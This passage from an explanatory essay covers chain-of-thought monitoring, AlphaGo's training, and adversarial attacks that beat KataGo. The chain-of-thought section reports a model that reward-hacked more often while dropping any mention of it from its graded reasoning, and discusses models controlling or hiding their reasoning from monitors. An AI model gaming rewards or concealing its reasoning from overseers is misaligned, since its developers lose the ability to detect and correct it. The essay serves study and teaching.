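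The penalty clearly changed what the model wrote about hacking, but the hacking itself became more common. Google compared the run with a similar one in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the grader. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. It is harder to say whether the penalty also contributed to the increase in hacking, because a model may find more hacks as training goes on anyway, and the quoted passage doesn't give the amount of hacking in the second run.

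A developer who watched only the reasoning would have thought the training was working. The DFKI researchers suspected a similar problem in one of their image classifiers, whose attribution maps seemed to have improved more than its decisions.

Some models may be better than others at keeping things out of their reasoning. Cheng reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than any current model on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models can control their chains of thought. Nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A high score makes a chain of thought that shows no problems less reassuring, though it doesn't show that the model is hiding anything.

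### Reading the reasoning without grading it

METR accepts that a chain of thought doesn't record every step behind an answer, but considers a complete record a very high bar that most safety work may not need to meet. It suggests treating the chain as a scratchpad for tasks that need memory or planning. Claude could add 36 and 59 without writing anything, so it didn't need its explanation of the method to get the answer. Written reasoning is more informative when the task is too hard to do without it.

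Suppose a task takes 20 steps, each building on the last, and a model can do only four before it has to write something down. It needs at least four intermediate notes to reach the answer. The notes may not be in plain English or explain why the model chose this approach, but the later steps depend on them, so a reader who understands them has a fair chance of seeing what the model is working toward. METR's experiments suggest that chains of thought might contain enough information for developers to monitor models in practice. Such monitoring is more useful for catching an elaborate plan than for catching a bias like the one caused by the professor's hint, because following a hint takes no working out.

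An expert also doesn't have to understand a calculation to correct it. If Claude answers 85 and the training data has 95, training adjusts the weights that contributed to the mistake, including those behind the estimate of 88, even if nobody knows that Claude estimates. HIL-SERL's robots improved in the same way, through a reward for the finished job. The weakness of such feedback, as in mathematics, is that it also reinforces bad methods that give the right result.

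Reading the chain of thought can help with that weakness even if it never affects the reward directly. When a chain of thought reveals a hack, a programmer can repair the tests that let it through. In the example with eight attempts, the silent hack would then score 0 along with the two that the model admitted, so the model would gain nothing by leaving hacks out of its reasoning. Only the two honest successes would earn a point, and their advantage would rise to 1.73. Similarly, a radiologist who finds a remark about the hospital in a model's reasoning could ask for more films from other hospitals instead of marking the remark as wrong.

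This depends on finding the fault in the tests or the data, and a repair for one hack may leave others open. Leaving the reasoning ungraded may not fully protect it. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so a model that learns to avoid certain admissions in its answers could start to avoid them in its reasoning too.

Changes in how developers build models could also leave experts with less written reasoning to read. In September 2026, news reports claimed that OpenAI's Astra model used recurrent depth, a technique that lets a model run its text through the same layers repeatedly before writing anything. If a model could do eight steps at a time instead of four, the 20-step task would need only two notes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher whom Hashim quotes, said that if the reports were true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

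*Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reports that safety researchers also say Astra reasons less in visible text. It notes that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-authored a 2025 paper asking developers to report this kind of change. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the chief scientist told critics OpenAI is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable.

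## Go programs: surpassing expert players and failing as none of them would

An expert reviewing a Go program sees its moves but no explanation of them. The best programs are also so strong that when an expert dislikes one of their moves, the expert is usually wrong. But every game has a winner, so researchers can measure the effect of expert feedback more cleanly than in medicine.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of the same colour form a group, and the opponent captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. A player typically has about 250 legal moves to choose from each turn, and a game lasts about 150 moves, so no computer can check every continuation.

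### AlphaGo: imitation, then practice

Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, describe how Google DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages:

1. A policy network learned to predict people's moves from 30 million positions on an online Go server. It named the move that the person played 57.0% of the time, compared with 44.4% for the best earlier system.
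2. A copy of this network played against earlier versions of itself, with a reward of 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It then beat the original network in more than 80% of games.
3. A value network learned to predict the winner from a position. It memorised the results when it trained on human games, because successive positions differ by one stone and share a winner. DeepMind therefore had the program play 30 million games against itself and took one position from each.

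During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which runs thousands of simulated continuations. At each turn in a simulation, it follows the move with the highest total of:

average value so far + c × network's probability × √(all visits) / (1 + visits to this move)

Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits. A move with a probability of 60%, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10 scores 0.10 + 0.6 × 10 / 81 = 0.17. A move with a probability of 10%, 4 visits and an average value of 0.15 scores 0.15 + 0.1 × 10 / 5 = 0.35, so the search tries that one next. When the search ends, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits.

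The search worked better with the network that imitated people than with the stronger one from the second stage. Silver and colleagues suggest that people consider a variety of promising moves, while reinforcement learning concentrates on a single best one. So human games were useful as a source of moves for the search to check.

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, 5–0, becoming the first program to beat a professional on the full-sized board without a handicap. A later version beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1 in March 2016. Scientific American reports that AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, in May 2017.

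### AlphaGo Zero: practice alone

Human knowledge may be too expensive, too unreliable or simply unavailable, as Silver and Hassabis (2017) wrote when DeepMind announced AlphaGo's successor. AlphaGo Zero used no human games at all. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, give its training loop:

1. A single network, with random weights at first, gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win.
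2. The program plays against itself, running 1,600 simulations before each move. The search usually finds better moves than the network would choose alone.
3. The network trains to predict the search's choices and the actual winner.
4. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55%, it takes over, and the loop returns to step 2.

Apart from a penalty on large weights, the loss for each position is:

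loss = (result − predicted result)² − sum over moves of (search probability × ln network probability)

Suppose the network gives two moves probabilities of 60% and 40%, but the search visits the first 400 times and the second 1,200 times. The search probabilities are then 25% and 75%. If the network predicted a result of 0.2 and the player wins, which counts as 1, the loss is 0.64 + 0.81 = 1.45. Training makes the second move more likely and raises the predicted result. The search therefore supplies a better action in each situation the policy reaches, as the expert does in DAgger.

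After three days of training and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0. DeepMind then trained a larger version for 40 days that beat AlphaGo Master 89–11. Master had a nearly identical design but was first trained on human games, and it had won all 60 of its online games against top professionals.

DeepMind also trained a network like AlphaGo Zero's purely to imitate people, then compared how well the networks predicted professional games:

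| Training | Professional moves predicted | Error in predicting the winner |
|---|---|---|
| Human moves | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-play for 3 days | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-play for 40 days, larger network | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The paper's text says that the human-trained network was better at predicting winners, but these figures show the reverse. The human-trained network did clearly agree with professionals' moves more often. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of starting from random play, so a developer who measured quality by agreement with experts would have chosen the weaker player.

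The comparison is a little unfair to human teaching, because the imitating network learned from amateurs' games and had no training through self-play. Master trained through self-play after learning from human games and still lost to AlphaGo Zero, although Master, unlike AlphaGo Zero, also used some hand-designed features. Human games gave a program a faster start but weren't necessary.

This worked because the rules of Go are exact. The program could work out the result of any move without a real board, and every game ended with a clear winner. It could also practise as much as its computers allowed. A person playing ten games a day would need more than 1,300 years to play 4.9 million games. By contrast, HIL-SERL's robots, which also outdid their operators, had to make each attempt in real time.

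Even in Go, DeepMind had to choose its scoring rule carefully. Human scoring is not well defined if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so AlphaGo Zero trained with stricter rules written for computers.

### How KataGo lost

KataGo, an open-source program released in 2019, learned by self-play in much the same way. Many enthusiasts and professionals use it to practise and to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learned only from its own side of each game, and used KataGo's network to predict the replies to its moves.

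The first adversary exploited the scoring rule. It left a few hopeless stones inside KataGo's territory. KataGo's network then passed, which let the adversary end the game. Human players would agree to remove such stones, but under the computer rules KataGo got no points for the area around them. This adversary won 99.9% of games when KataGo used no search. Wang and colleagues then added a rule against passing too early, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games in a new test.

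They trained a second adversary against this protected version, and it found a real weakness in KataGo's play. The adversary lures KataGo into building a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. It also beat KataGo without the passing rule:

| KataGo's simulations per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 | 97% |
| 1 million | 82% |
| 10 million | 72% |

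With 4,096 simulations, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million simulations take more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last two rows come from only 50 games each, but the adversary won a clear majority of them.

The adversary is a poor player and loses to human amateurs. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before it lost the ring. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without a computer. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone.

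### Attempts to correct the weakness

In December 2022, KataGo's developer, David Wu, changed its training so that a small share of its practice games started from positions where an opponent was building such a trap. The researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, puts the share at about 0.1%. The change worked against the original adversary, which lost all 50 games to a May 2023 version of KataGo using 32 simulations per move. But after further training against the new versions, the adversary won 47% of games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations per move, still by capturing rings.

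Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested Wu's correction again, along with two other defences. In the first of these, an adversary and KataGo took turns training against each other for nine rounds. For the second, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They then trained new adversaries against each program:

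| Defence | Attack | Simulations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu's positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Wu's positions, December 2023 | Two-stone "gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Wu's positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
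| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the adversary capture two stones, and a rule against repeating a position then stops KataGo from recapturing.

The defences made attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary, the attack in the first row won only 27% of games at 65,536 simulations. The separately trained adversary in the fifth row won 4% at 4,096. But 512 simulations are enough for superhuman play, and the fifth-row adversary took less than 5% of the computing used to train the program it beat. These tests stop at May 2024, so newer versions of KataGo may resist attacks better.

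Tseng and colleagues found that training against any one fixed attack worked and took little compute, but the defense didn't carry over to slightly different rings, although people find all the variants about equally easy to handle. The transformer's losses rule out the convolutional design as the cause. Tseng and colleagues now suspect self-play, because a program that plays only against itself may never need to learn to judge a ring correctly.

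### Errors where nobody expects them

In *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) argue that society is good at catching human errors because people know roughly when to expect them. People make mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired, and they often admit that they don't know. They write that language models make mistakes seemingly at random and state them with full confidence, so a model might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to suggest that cabbages eat goats. If that is right, an expert who checks the parts of a task that people find difficult will miss many of a model's errors.

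KataGo was highly confident while making a blunder that a beginner could avoid, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness in the three years since the program's release. But its errors were far from random, because most of the effective attacks involved a ring of stones. Once the Go expert knew this, he could win almost whenever he liked. So a program's errors can follow a regular pattern where human experience gives no reason to look.

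Schneier and Sanders suggest asking a model the same question in several ways and combining its answers, which removes random errors but not systematic ones. KataGo already averages its network's output over rotated and mirrored copies of the board and then checks thousands of continuations, but it still lost.

Having experts review more ordinary games wouldn't help much either. If a fault shows up in one ordinary game out of 10,000, an expert who reviews 300 games has a 3% chance of seeing it, whereas an adversary trained to find it can produce it in nearly every game. For faults like this, it makes more sense to have a program search for failures and ask experts to explain what it finds.

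Schneier and Sanders also propose training models to make more human-like mistakes, by penalising unintelligible ones more heavily. This requires knowing which outputs are mistakes. AlphaGo Zero came to prefer some corner openings that professionals had never known. A judge who penalised strange moves would have discouraged these along with the blunders, and could only have told them apart by the results of games.

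### Correcting a program without understanding it

Wu could correct KataGo without knowing how its network evaluated a ring of stones, just as a developer could correct Claude's addition without knowing that Claude estimates. KataGo learned from the results of the practice games.

Wang and colleagues compared how the network processed two positions that differed by one stone, so that the ring was complete in one and open in the other. A few of the network's internal signals responded very differently to the two positions, and Wu's training had changed those same signals. Even so, the correction didn't extend to every kind of ring. A teacher can tell a beginner to count the empty points around the ring, and the beginner can apply that rule to a ring of any shape. KataGo's training could give examples of the rule but couldn't state it, and the network did not learn the rule from the examples.

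Experts can also learn from the programs. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind system, learned chess by playing against itself. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero and showed four top grandmasters positions that illustrated them. All four got better at solving such positions. The group is tiny, but the result suggests that people can understand at least some of what a superhuman program knows.

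Professional Go players also seem to have changed how they play. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measures how far groups of stones and contested areas depend on one another in professional games from 1980 to 2026. The measure depends on the number of links as well as their strength, so it is 0.1 for two groups linked with a strength of 0.1, and 0.2 for three groups all linked that strongly. Professionals' games have become more interconnected and are now close to those of Leela Zero, another self-taught program.

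AI can't fully explain the rise, because it began after 2008, when professionals were still much better than any program. But the rise peaked between 2016 and 2019, just after AlphaGo's victories. Cerioli and colleagues used KataGo to compute the measure, which could have biased it toward that program's style of play, but they checked it against Leela Zero.

Professionals could learn good moves from KataGo for years without discovering that it fails when the ring appears, because the ring hardly ever comes up between two players who are both trying to play well.

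### Tasks without an exact score

AlphaGo Zero's method for surpassing experts requires an objective result, such as who won a game, whether a proof checker accepts a proof, or whether a plug is in its socket. Research proposals have no such result, so when a model disagrees with the experts on a test like TASTE, developers can't settle who is right with a match, as DeepMind could.

Weaknesses in other AI systems are probably also hard to correct from examples. Tseng and colleagues expect robustness to be harder to achieve in open-ended tasks, where an attacker has many more options than on a Go board. Shortcuts in image classifiers also proved hard to remove. However, if self-play caused KataGo's blind spot, language models may be less prone to such faults, since they learn from text that people wrote. A developer can also give a language model a general rule in words, which nobody could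 do for KataGo.

Searching for failures automatically is harder without a score. KataGo's adversary learned from wins and losses, but an adversary that tries to make a health chatbot give bad advice needs a judge to decide whether the advice is bad. It will find cases where the judge is wrong as well as cases where the chatbot is, and an expert has to separate the two. That is easy when the chatbot says something obviously false, such as that cabbages eat goats, but much harder when it recommends a plausible dose of a drug the expert has never prescribed.
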